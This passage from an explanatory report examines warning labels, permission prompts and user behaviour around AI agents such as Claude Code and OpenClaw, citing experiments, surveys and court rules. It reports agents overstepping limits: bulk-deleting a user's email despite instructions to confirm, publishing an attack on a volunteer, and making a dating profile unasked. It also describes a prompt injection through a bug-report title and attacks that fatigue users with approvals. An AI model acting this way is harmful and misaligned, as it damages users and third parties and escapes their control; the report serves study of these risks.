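Users of agents get some of the feedback that Jones's participants needed, such as seeing that a program doesn't run or that the agent has booked the wrong flight. Other failures are hard to see, because an agent that follows hidden instructions may still finish the user's task. A user whose agent has booked four trips correctly could also become more willing to connect another account, although a clean record doesn't prove that an agent is safe, just as it doesn't for a familiar website.

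Even when users notice that something has gone wrong, they may misjudge the cause. After four wrong answers, participants in the first experiment thought the assistant was about as likely to be making honest errors as to be following someone's instructions to mislead them. A user who sees a hijacked agent do something odd could similarly take it for a bug and carry on.

The chatbot findings apply most directly when an agent's own statements affect how much access it gets. For example, an agent might report that an add-on is safe or recommend connecting a second account to finish a job. The user must then decide whether to believe it, as Jones's participants did. An ordinary agent isn't instructed to argue for a wrong answer, but an attacker could add such instructions through prompt injection.

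## What repeated permission prompts do to users of coding agents

A label that advises careful use of a coding agent leaves users to work out when to be careful, and the obvious time is when a permission prompt appears. These prompts share some of the features that made browser warnings work: they interrupt the user just before the action, and refusing takes one keystroke. But malware warnings are rare, while an agent that needs approval for most actions can show a user dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. People who see that many approve nearly all of them, and the best available experiment suggests that they approve most of the dangerous ones too.

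### Habituation

Habituation means paying less attention to a signal as it repeats. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) explain in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* that people form a mental model of a warning when they first see it. If the next warning matches, they unconsciously rely on the model and look less closely at the screen.

The researchers watched this happen in fifteen people, who lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how severe each warning was. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the other half changed each time, for example by turning red or wobbling.

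Activity in the brain areas that process images fell as the warnings repeated. Over the week, the average number of times a participant's eyes paused on a warning fell from 9.1 to 7.4. Attention only partly recovered overnight. Attention fell more slowly for the warnings that changed.

Someone can glance at a warning and still obey it, so Vance and colleagues also ran a field experiment. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three phone apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store showed a warning that listed what the app would be able to do. The students knew not to install an app that could do any of four things, such as delete their photos or charge their credit card. At first they refused 87% of these apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same refused 55%, and those whose warnings changed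 in appearance refused 76%.

The gap between 55% and 76% is probably due to attention. Some students may have learned that nothing bad happened when they ignored the list, but that was equally true in both groups. The students saw only about five lists a day, and more than a third of these contained a forbidden permission. A coding agent asks for permission far more often, and nearly always for something harmless, so habituation should be a bigger problem for its users.

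### What users of Claude Code do

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives the most detailed figures on a coding agent. It reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Earlier that year, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%.

Users rejected 39% of plans, however. In plan mode, Claude Code reads the code, writes a plan and waits for approval before editing anything. Anthropic sees the contrast as a sign that many people approve the smaller requests by reflex. That is plausible, but a plan also gives people more to disagree with. Rejecting one is a normal part of working with the agent, since users can choose "No, keep planning" and then say what to change. A developer who rejects a plan because it uses the wrong software library might still overlook a dangerous step in it.

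Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Apparently 5% of users allowed any command at all, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. Anthropic considers the two practically equivalent, since a Python program can do almost anything. 62% of users had either tried bypass mode or told Claude Code not to ask again about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

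The 97% approval rate excludes prompts that users have switched off, so it leaves out many of the people who found prompts most tiresome.

An earlier Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose with experience, according to The Decoder. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports. The rate rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, according to the copy of the study in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). So some people who stop approving each step may be watching the agent and stepping in when it goes wrong. That can work for a slow mistake they can see and undo, but a command can delete a database before they have time to interrupt it.

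### A switch with "dangerously" in its name

A user can start Claude Code in bypass mode by typing "dangerously-skip-permissions". A quarter of sessions start in this mode, so an alarming name is not enough to make a setting rare.

We can't tell from the 25% figure whether the word "dangerously" in the switch's name deters people, attracts them or does neither, because nobody appears to have measured how many would use the same switch under a neutral name. If half of all sessions would then start in bypass mode, the word is preventing a great deal of use, but if only 15% would, it is attracting people.

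The figure counts sessions, so heavy users weigh more than occasional ones. It also doesn't show how many people saw the word and went ahead, because users can turn the mode on with a plainer command, "permission-mode bypassPermissions", or save it as their default. Anthropic hasn't published how many sessions began each way. It also hasn't said how many ran on isolated machines, so the share that were risky is unknown.

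Since both commands already work, Anthropic could test the effect of the name fairly easily. It could randomly assign new users to instructions that show one command or the other, then compare how many turn the mode on and where they run it. Comparing people who already use each command wouldn't help much, because they chose the command themselves.

OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode with the much less alarming name "Full Access". *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that users switch to it because approvals frustrate them. The OpenAI researchers don't say how many switch, and the two products differ in too many ways for a comparison to show the effect of the name. Within OpenAI, they also found "a sizable minority" of users who let Codex run any command beginning with "python" outside its protected environment.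 One person had permanently approved a command that launches Codex with a switch named "yolo". Users of both products have found much the same ways around the prompts, which suggests that the interruptions matter more than the alternative's name.

### What an approval rate can't show

The right approval rate depends on how many prompts are dangerous, so a rate of 97% doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. The table shows how four reviewers might respond.

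| Reviewer | Approval rate | Dangerous prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejects only the dangerous prompt | 99.9% | Caught |
| Approves everything unread | 100% | Missed |
| Rejects the dangerous prompt and 29 harmless ones | 97% | Caught |
| Rejects 30 harmless prompts | 97% | Missed |

A perfect reviewer approves more prompts than Anthropic's users did. The last two reviewers both match the users' approval rate, but only one of them would prevent any harm, so the rate isn't good evidence that users were paying attention to danger. Rejections aren't good evidence of this either, because people often refuse a harmless command when they want the job done another way.

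Trębacz and colleagues describe an automated reviewer for OpenAI's Codex that examines each request to act outside the protected environment. In OpenAI's data, it approved about 99% of these requests, a rate that boredom can't explain because the reviewer is software.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people miss dangers unless more than 3% of prompts are dangerous. If 10 prompts in 100 were dangerous, someone who rejected three prompts must have approved at least seven dangerous ones. Nobody knows what share of Claude Code's prompts are dangerous, but most are probably for routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges.

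### The planted command

A better test is to show people a command they should refuse and record what they do. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

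Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with habituation, but it could also reflect differences between the users. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the planted command at random. If people who click quickly get through more prompts, the group that saw the command late may have contained more careless people from the start. The rate would then fall even if nobody became less attentive.

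The early result is arguably worse news, because about five testers in six approved the dangerous command before the session had much time to tire them. If the share who did not approve it had stayed at 17% throughout, the overall result would have been only slightly better than 13.6%. Testers could have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from earlier work, but they may also have misunderstood the command or not cared what happened in a test environment.

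Independent evidence suggests that more attention wouldn't be enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent, ran tests and inspected its output. They still missed hidden defects because they never ran the check that would have exposed them. They were about equally confident on all the tasks, although they found far more of the defects on some than on others.

Prompts can also leave out what a user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effects. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file, which even a careful reader can't see from the prompt. These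 are reports of things going wrong, so they don't show how often approvals go well.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, in its work on attacks against agents, anticipates some that deliberately tire users with approval requests. If the 5% figure is roughly right, an attacker who can make an agent send 50 harmless requests before a harmful one has a good chance of getting the harmful one approved.

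### A company with a product to promote

Anthropic published the experiment in an announcement that it was replacing most permission prompts with automated checks, so it had an interest in showing that people review commands badly. It also chose which commands counted as clearly dangerous, and the announcement doesn't list them. A command to erase the whole disk would be a fair test of attention, but a subtle one that uploads a password file would partly test expertise. The testers' skill therefore matters too, and the descriptions of them differ. Anthropic's text calls them "professional testers", while the software developer Simon Willison (2026) reports in his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the caption of Anthropic's chart calls them "paid developers".

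On the other hand, the result reflects badly on a safeguard that Anthropic itself had made the default. Anthropic's earlier post also conceded that automated review is "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully, which suggests the company wasn't only trying to sell the feature. Willison, who has no stake in the product, accepts that asking people to approve an action every few steps won't make them behave safely, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims, especially those about prompt injection.

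The testers also had little reason to protect somebody else's test environment. A developer whose own company's data is at stake might well refuse more often than 13.6% of the time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, gives some support for this. About 31% of those who answered the questions on permissions said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. Three interviewees said they paid less attention when the agent was working in a controlled environment.

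Anthropic also examined sessions from people's own projects that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated checks. So people do approve such actions when their own work is at risk. The comparison between the two modes is weaker evidence, because users choose the mode. Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and if they follow that advice, the manual sessions will include more work in which a mistake does serious damage.

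### What independent studies found

No independent team appears to have repeated the planted-command experiment with programmers. The closest study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), tested people who don't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people, who had to approve or deny every action, blocked about 60% of those seven.

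| | Anthropic's experiment | Yan's per-action group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 1,053 paid testers | 34 people outside software |
| Setting | Coding in a test environment | Simulated day, about 11 minutes including questionnaires |
| What the prompt showed | A command | A plain-language description |
| Actions to refuse | 1 per session | 7 of 18 |
| Why refuse them | Clearly dangerous | Outside the user's request |
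| Share refused | 13.6% | 59.6% |

People can evidently do much better than 13.6% under some conditions. Yan's participants had only 18 prompts to answer, could understand all of them and often saw one that deserved a refusal. The experiment can't show which of these helped most. Some of the actions were also mild enough that approving them was hardly reckless. 88% of the group let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, for example, while 35% let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

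That level of care took the group an average of 142 seconds, or about eight seconds per prompt. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a programmer reading at that pace would spend more than two hours on prompts for every dangerous one. The real figure would probably be higher, because computer commands are harder to read than Yan's descriptions. A programmer who stops reading under those conditions may be making a mistake, but the temptation is understandable.

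Many programmers admit to taking little care with permission prompts. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of 16 users, only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away.

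About 77% of those surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, but people tend to overstate their diligence in self-reports. If Anthropic's testers had the same intention, most didn't act on it when the dangerous command appeared. The two groups are different, though, and only the survey respondents were describing their real work.

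The evidence is strongest that many people stop reading frequent prompts, which the surveys, OpenAI's observations and older research on security warnings all support. The 13.6% figure comes from a single experiment by a company with a stake in the result, and it could be far off for professionals working on code they care about. But the true figure would have to be several times higher for permission prompts to look like a reliable safeguard.

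### Automated review as the new default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It is the default on every plan in recent versions, and in late October Anthropic began extending it to most of its other Claude apps. The first time a session starts this way, the user sees a notice with a link to an explanation.

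The new default has the most effect on people who never chose a mode. In auto mode, Claude Code also ignores very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, which restores some review for people whose rules had removed most of it. But people who saved bypass mode as their default keep it unless they accept a one-time offer to change, and anyone can still use the "dangerously" switch. The new default is therefore least likely to affect the people who take the most risk.

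Auto mode makes the remaining prompts rarer and probably more important. For example, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the automated check has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. According to habituation theory, people should pay more attention to these prompts because they haven't just clicked through dozens of others.

Yan's experiment gives a reason for doubt. Another group of participants first set general rules, such as whether the agent could spend money freely, had to ask first, or could never spend it. They mostly chose "ask". They then saw an average of 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that saw every prompt. The comparison is imperfect because each person's rules determined which prompts appeared. But the group that set rules also blocked less overreach overall,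 by about 20 percentage points. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel protected. People who know that an automated check monitors the agent might relax in the same way, but nobody appears to have tested this by planting a dangerous command among the few prompts they still see.

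## Who installs an agent that its makers call dangerous

Permission prompts can only help people who have already installed an agent. How much help they need depends partly on who they are, and a label may affect who installs the agent by deterring some kinds of people more than others.

OpenClaw is a good case to study because it attracted a very large following despite warnings. One of its maintainers called it too dangerous for people who can't use a command line, and governments and security experts also advised caution.

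### A year of growth and warnings

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw on November 24, 2025, under the name Warelay. It was called Clawdbot for most of January 2026. After trademark complaints from Anthropic, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot and then, three days later, on January 30, OpenClaw. Users send the agent instructions through a messaging app, and it works on their own computers, often while they are doing something else.

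The usual measure of OpenClaw's growth is its number of stars on GitHub, a website where developers share code. Anyone with an account can star a project with one click, to bookmark it or show approval. OpenClaw passed 100,000 stars in late January, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to build and secure a personal AI agent with OpenClaw*. It had 247,000 on March 2. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had more than 370,000 by August.

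The best-known warning dates from the project's period of fastest growth. On Discord, a chat service, a maintainer known as Shadow warned anyone who can't understand how to run a command line, a window for controlling a computer by typing instructions, that "this is far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely". TechCrunch reported the remark on January 30. Unlike the word "experimental", it gives readers a way to judge whether the warning applies to them. But Shadow posted it in a chat room for people already interested in the project, so many others would have heard of it only through the news.

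OpenClaw's security documentation gives a milder warning. It describes the software as "both a product and an experiment" and says that no set-up is perfectly secure. It advises users to start with the smallest access that works and widen it as they gain confidence.

Outsiders often gave blunter warnings. In late January, researchers at Cisco called personal agents like OpenClaw a "security nightmare". They had tested a third-party "skill", an add-on that teaches the agent to do a particular task, and found that it secretly sent data elsewhere. *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) reports that in February, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, suggested average users might want to stay away unless they wanted to become the subject of security research. Ben Seri, co-founder of the security company Zafran, advised people to experiment as if they were handling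 explosives in a chemistry lab.

In March, Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw in government agencies, state-owned companies and banks, while several local governments announced plans to build an industry around it. In published guidance, Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, allows the use of OpenClaw but tells users to understand the risks and add their own safeguards.

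| Date | Growth and changes | Warnings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | First release | |
| Late January 2026 | 100,000 stars | Shadow's remark, Cisco's tests |
| February | Steinberger announces a move to OpenAI | Security experts advise ordinary users to be careful or stay away |
| March | 247,000 stars | Chinese authorities restrict official use |
| August | More than 370,000 stars, version 2.0 | Reviewers criticise the new version's security |

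The timing of OpenClaw's growth doesn't show whether warnings attract or deter people. It gained about 147,000 stars in the five weeks or so after the first prominent warnings, or more than 4,000 a day, but growth fell to between about 700 and 800 a day after March, when the Chinese restrictions came in.

One problem is that popularity causes warnings. Security researchers and journalists have little reason to examine a tool that nobody uses, so warnings will tend to appear while a tool is growing fastest, even if they have no effect on that growth.

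In the week when Shadow's remark appeared in the press, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that it had more than 1.5 million registered agents in less than a week, and Willison (2026) called it "the most interesting place on the internet right now". The publicity around Moltbook could easily have brought OpenClaw more users than any warning did. The slowdown after March may have happened because most of the developers who follow such projects had already starred it.

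Stars are also a poor measure of use, because people can star a project they never install or install one without starring it. Even perfect installation figures wouldn't show what would have happened without the warnings, because there is no otherwise identical agent without warnings to compare with OpenClaw.

Goldman writes that OpenClaw spent weeks showing how reckless agents can get while "attracting a devoted following in the process". Seri attributes this following to the lack of restrictions, telling her, "The only rule is that it has no rules." Shea-Blymyer thinks that giving an agent more access makes it more fun and more dangerous. On this account, the access attracts people and the warnings are a side effect of it, so someone who wants an agent that can do everything would choose OpenClaw whether or not anyone had called it dangerous.

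### The harms and who suffered them

In late February, Summer Yue, who leads AI safety work at Meta's superintelligence lab, described losing control of her own OpenClaw agent, according to Krebs on Security. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her email in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini it was working on. Few users know more about AI safety than Yue, so expertise alone isn't enough protection. An account without permission to delete mail would have stopped the agent even when it didn't follow her instruction.

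Many owners run the agent on a Mac mini that they leave on all day, according to Scientific American's *OpenClaw*. Using a separate computer protects the files on their main one, but not an inbox they've connected to the agent.

Many other users probably didn't realize that they had left their agents open to intruders, so they were not necessarily bold. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security for a living, found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels that anyone on the internet could reach. Krebs on Security reports that an intruder could use a badly configured panel to collect the owner's login credentials, read months of private messages and change what the owner saw.

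*Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, November 2026) reported on add-ons, called skills, that infected computers running either system. The number of malicious skills doesn't show how many people installed one.

Some of the people affected had never agreed to any risk and had no chance to heed a label. Reporters who examined MoltMatch, an experimental dating site for agents, found a profile that used photographs of a Malaysian model without her consent. Willison describes a case in which an OpenClaw agent published a post attacking a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a popular tool for drawing charts, after the volunteer rejected the agent's code. Jack Luo, a computer science student, had by contrast set up his own agent to explore what it could do, but he found that it had created a MoltMatch profile for him and was screening possible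 partners, which he hadn't explicitly asked it to do.

Krebs on Security reports that an update to Cline, an AI coding assistant, installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of computers without their owners' consent. On January 28, an attacker had hidden an instruction in the title of a Cline bug report. An AI agent that sorted the bug reports read the title, and the attacker then exploited several other weaknesses to slip a malicious package into the official update. The owners never visited OpenClaw's download page, so no wording there could have deterred them.

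These cases show what can go wrong but not how often. Yue's story became famous partly because of her job, and reporters are unlikely to cover someone whose agent has sorted email without trouble for six months.

### A test that people can pass by copying one line

Shadow's remark treats the command line as a test of whether someone can use OpenClaw safely, but the test is easy to pass. *Who is OpenClaw for?*, a post on a personal blog, points out that people can install the software by copying a single line into the command line and following a guided set-up. It argues that people who can do this often lack the technical knowledge to understand the access they are granting. Knowing how to paste a command also does little to help someone judge whether a skill is malicious.

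*The lobster in the machine*, published by the United Nations University, explains that people needed to write code to use earlier agent software, while OpenClaw made agents available to anyone who could type a WhatsApp message. IMDA likewise attributes OpenClaw's popularity largely to how easy it is to use straight after installation, including its ready access to local files. It also says that the software has limited built-in security controls, so users have to supply their own. OpenClaw's ease of use therefore attracts many people who can't add those controls.

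The names of OpenClaw's settings don't help newcomers much either. More than a dozen settings have "dangerously" in their names, including one that turns off the check on which device is connecting to the control panel. Most are options that an ordinary user would never touch. A newcomer who avoids them all will still have an agent that can run any command without asking, because the default that allows this has the value "full".

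OpenClaw's documentation offers a stricter configuration, which users can copy in about a minute, and a command that checks for risky settings. The stricter configuration stops the agent from running any commands and limits its access to files. Users would have to restore some of those abilities before the agent could do much of what made it famous.

Some people who try OpenClaw give it up. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that its reviewer was enthusiastic at first but concluded that the software was unsafe without "serious technical expertise and oversight". The reviewer also called its promise a mirage, so disappointment was part of the reason. Uninstall figures would not separate safety concerns from disappointment.

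### How much risk early users accept

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers described the first people to adopt a new technology as venturesome, tolerant of uncertainty, and often with enough money to absorb a loss if the technology fails. OpenClaw's first users seem to have been similar. In February, Shea-Blymyer was glad that hobbyists were trying it before companies did, because they would reveal many of its problems.

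There is little direct evidence about OpenClaw users' tolerance for risk. James Wilson, technology editor of a security news programme, told Krebs on Security that far too many people were "just spinning this up on their laptop", installing OpenClaw on personal devices with no isolation. He said he wouldn't feel comfortable doing that himself. Wilson was giving an informed impression and had not measured how common this is.

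Knowing about security doesn't always make people wary of agents. Goldman cites a survey of 1,200 security professionals by the software company Ivanti, in which 77% were at least somewhat comfortable with autonomous AI systems acting without human oversight. The survey was about AI systems in general, and people who are comfortable with them in principle may not run one dangerously. Still, the result fits the browser data, in which people who seemed technically skilled often ignored warnings more than others did.

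Companies' attitudes can also change quickly. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compared OpenClaw to a virus in February, but by May Microsoft was internally testing a product based on it. Microsoft may have had good reasons, since a large company can add protections that a hobbyist can't. Still, people who remember the comparison may take the original warning less seriously when they see Microsoft building on OpenClaw.

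### A survey of people who had already tried it

In *Examining Users' Behavioural Intention to Use OpenClaw Through the Cognition-Affect-Conation Framework*, Du (2026) surveyed 436 people who had used OpenClaw. Respondents rated statements such as "Using OpenClaw involves potential risks" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

On average, users rated the risk slightly above the midpoint, at 3.18, and their distrust slightly below it, at 2.94. Their intention to keep using OpenClaw was much higher, at 3.90. So most probably knew about the risk but were not very worried about it.

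Du then used structural equation modelling, a statistical method for estimating how several attitudes relate. Users who saw more risk distrusted OpenClaw more (β = 0.28), and users who distrusted it more had a weaker intention to keep using it (β = −0.22). A β of 0.28 means that the model predicts 0.28 standard deviations more distrust for each standard deviation increase in perceived risk, other things being equal.

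Multiplying the two numbers gives a link of about −0.06 between perceived risk and intention through distrust. On the five-point scale, that is a tiny difference of roughly 0.04 points. The simple correlation between perceived risk and intention is larger, at −0.29, probably in part because people who saw more risk also tended to see fewer benefits and have a worse opinion of OpenClaw in general. Du's model includes no direct path from perceived risk to intention or to users' overall attitude.

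This is some evidence against the idea that OpenClaw's users generally like it because it is dangerous. If they did, those who saw the most risk should have been the most eager to keep using it. A minority might still be attracted by the danger, since an average doesn't rule that out.

The survey can't show how many people the danger put off, because Du excluded anyone who hadn't used OpenClaw, including people who read a warning and closed the page. Recruiting through groups devoted to AI tools was less likely to reach people who installed the agent and soon abandoned it. Excluding non-users may also have weakened the link between perceived risk and intention. Perceived risk could have been a much stronger deterrent among everyone who considered OpenClaw than it was among users, because someone who sees a serious risk and has little use for an agent probably won't install one. The users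 who see a serious risk will therefore mostly be those with a strong reason to want it.

Du surveyed people only once, so the results also can't show which attitude came first. A person who enjoys using the agent may come to see it as less risky. Du didn't ask whether people had read a warning, which accounts they had connected or whether the agent asked before acting.

About 63% of the respondents were men, 53% were between 18 and 29, and 59% had a postgraduate degree. Students made up 42% of the sample and academics 21%. Du recruited them through a survey platform and online communities, so these figures don't describe OpenClaw's users as a whole. For the same reason, they don't show that warnings attracted young men, although the older research on films and games gives reason to expect it.

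### What users wrote on Reddit

Ma and colleagues collected about 1.1 million unsolicited Reddit posts and comments that mentioned OpenClaw or one of its earlier names between January 31 and April 26, 2026. An AI model picked out first-person accounts of using the agent or trying to, then labelled each one with what the writer cared about, which part of the agent was involved, and whether the writer got what they wanted. This left 73,093 posts, of which 44,767 described a result of using the agent. The table shows the number of posts about some of these results and how often the writers got what they cared about.

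| Result described | Posts | Writer's concern met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the agent completed the task | 18,646 | 67.7% |
| Money and other resources used | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| Work of supervising the agent | 1,914 | 29.4% |
| Exposure to risk | 1,026 | 10.7% |

Only about 2% of these posts were mainly about exposure to risk. Users wrote about the agent's running costs nearly seven times as often. That doesn't prove that they were reckless, because they get a bill every month but may never see a security problem. Still, a warning about stolen data has to compete with those bills for their attention.

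About a tenth of all the posts concerned what the agent may access and who controls that access, which Ma and colleagues call "bounded reach". Of these posts, 719 described exposure to risk, mostly access that users had granted during setup rather than damage they had suffered. One user was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". Another ran OpenClaw on a rented cloud computer to keep it away from personal files.

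This suggests that some people respond to a danger by changing how they set the agent up, not by giving it up.

The finding that users wrote about access rather than damage rests on a random sample of 20 posts that the researchers read. The AI model labelled all 719 posts, but its "risk" label covered both harm that had happened and harm that the writer expected. If one in ten of the 719 posts had described real damage, a random sample of 20 would have included none of them about 12% of the time.

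Other users kept giving the agent more access. One was arranging to give it a phone number and "access to a debit card". Another, who had no coding knowledge, asked how to get it to open programs and search the web on its own. Ma and colleagues conclude that users who valued the agent's independence expanded its access rather than withdrawing it. OpenClaw's advice is to widen access as confidence grows, but a user's confidence can grow after a run of good luck.

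Some posts came from people well outside Shadow's intended audience. One person asked about "Openclaw for non-techie" before installing anything. Another user thought OpenClaw was popular because of what it let people with little or no technical skill do. Ma and colleagues don't say how many such people there were or whether any had seen Shadow's remark.

The study counted posts rather than people, so a few frequent posters could have a large influence. Its labels also contain some errors. In a check of 400 posts, people usually agreed with the AI model's labels, but they had seen those labels before choosing their own. Like Du's survey, the study largely leaves out people who were deterred by a warning, because the researchers kept only accounts from people who had at least tried to use the agent.

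### How a label can change the mix of users

Neither study can show how many dangerous set-ups a label prevents, because neither followed both the people who stayed away and the people who installed the agent. An invented example shows why both groups matter. Suppose an agent has 20,000 bold users, half of whom run it dangerously, and 80,000 cautious users, a tenth of whom do. The maker then adds a label that halves the cautious group. In a second version of the example, the label also attracts 10,000 more bold users.

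| | No label | Cautious group halved | 10,000 bold people also attracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bold users | 20,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Cautious users | 80,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Dangerous set-ups | 18,000 | 14,000 | 19,000 |
| Dangerous set-ups as a share of users | 18% | 23% | 27% |

If the label only deters people, it prevents 4,000 dangerous set-ups, even though the average user is now riskier. If it also attracts the bold newcomers, there are 1,000 more dangerous set-ups than there would be without a label, even though the agent has lost 30% of its users.

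At these rates, one extra bold user cancels out the benefit of deterring five cautious ones, so a label could deter far more people than it attracts and still make things worse. The label does more harm than good once it attracts more than 8,000 bold users.

The share of bold users rises from 20% to 33% in the middle column and 43% in the last, so someone who surveyed users before and after the label was added could wrongly conclude that it had made people reckless.

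The example assumes that temperament determines who uses the agent dangerously, but the people who left their control panels open to the internet may have been cautious and badly informed. If a third of the cautious group ran the agent dangerously because they didn't understand its settings, halving the cautious group would prevent about 13,000 dangerous set-ups instead of 4,000. This is the best argument for a warning like Shadow's, which is aimed at people who lack skill rather than nerve. The warning would work better with a test of the right skill, such as whether users can explain which accounts the agent can reach.

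Persuading bold users to change their set-up could also make a large difference. Suppose the label in the last column includes an instruction that lowers the share of bold users who run the agent dangerously from 50% to 40%. The total number of people running it dangerously falls from 19,000 to 16,000, which is fewer than with no label, even though the label attracted 10,000 more bold people.

Nobody knows the real numbers for OpenClaw, and stars, surveys of users and Reddit posts can't supply them.

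### When installation gets easier

A difficult set-up can deter people as effectively as a warning label, even if they don't read warnings. OpenClaw's developers have been making set-up easier. Version 2.0, released on August 30, 2026, gives new users a clearer path from download to a first useful conversation, according to OpenClaw's *Get started*. A guided set-up can reuse people's existing AI subscriptions, and it checks that the chosen AI model works before saving it.

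The protections didn't improve to the same extent. The Register noted in its review that the isolated environment for running untrusted code was still off by default and that the software stored passwords unencrypted. It concluded that the release made OpenClaw easier for more people to install without making it secure by default.

Easier installation probably brings in people who are more cautious than the hobbyists of January but know less about computers. In the invented example, suppose that another 100,000 users arrive, all of them cautious. The share of users with a dangerous set-up falls from 18% to 14%, but the number of dangerous set-ups rises from 18,000 to 28,000. A maker could truthfully announce that its users had become safer on average, even though 10,000 more of them were at risk.

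The same reasoning applies to the agents that companies aimed at the mass market in autumn 2026, including Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots and Instinct. The maintainer of a free project loses nothing by telling people without technical skills to stay away, but a company that wants millions of ordinary customers can hardly do that, so its warnings are less likely to keep those people out. If its customers resemble the general public more than OpenClaw's first users did, fewer of them will seek out risky settings, but fewer will notice when a default is risky. OpenClaw's history can't be used to predict how many will run these agents dangerously. That will depend heavily on what the agents can access and do by default.

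## What a disclaimer does in court

Makers write "as is" and "use at your own risk" to avoid bearing the loss when an agent deletes files or gives away private data. In the United States, this wording protects makers well against customers who complain that the product was poor, but much less well when a safer design would have prevented an injury. It rarely binds an injured person who never agreed to it. In the European Union, a new law stops makers from using disclaimers to avoid liability for certain kinds of harm, starting with products placed on the market from December 9, 2026.

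An injured person can usually sue on several grounds, and a disclaimer that defeats one claim may not affect another. Most of the American rules are state law, so the details vary by state. The main cases here involve a tyre, a car and two chatbots, so applying them to AI agents takes some guesswork.

### Breach of warranty

A warranty is a promise about a product. Sellers make express warranties through what they say about it. The law adds implied warranties to a sale, chiefly that the product is fit for its ordinary use, unless the seller excludes them.

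The phrase "as is" has its strongest effect in court. Nearly every state has adopted the sales rules of the Uniform Commercial Code. Under the Massachusetts version, *Section 2-316*, expressions like "as is" and "with all faults" normally exclude all implied warranties. *California Civil Code Section 1791.3* gives the two phrases the same meaning for consumer goods. "Use at your own risk" isn't one of the listed examples, though a court could accept it as other language that makes the exclusion plain. A separate Massachusetts section makes even "as is" exclusions unenforceable for consumer goods.

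These rules are meant to protect buyers from surprise, according to the official comment in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*. A seller therefore can't cancel an express promise in the small print. Under the New York State Senate's *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties* (2014), a disclaimer has no effect where a court can't reasonably reconcile it with an express warranty. If a court treated NVIDIA's offer of a place to experiment "without risk" as a promise rather than sales talk, the warning further down the same page might not cancel it.

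These rules cover sales of goods. Courts have long disagreed about how far they apply to software, and a free AI agent isn't sold, so its users may have no warranty claim that a disclaimer could block.

### Failure to warn

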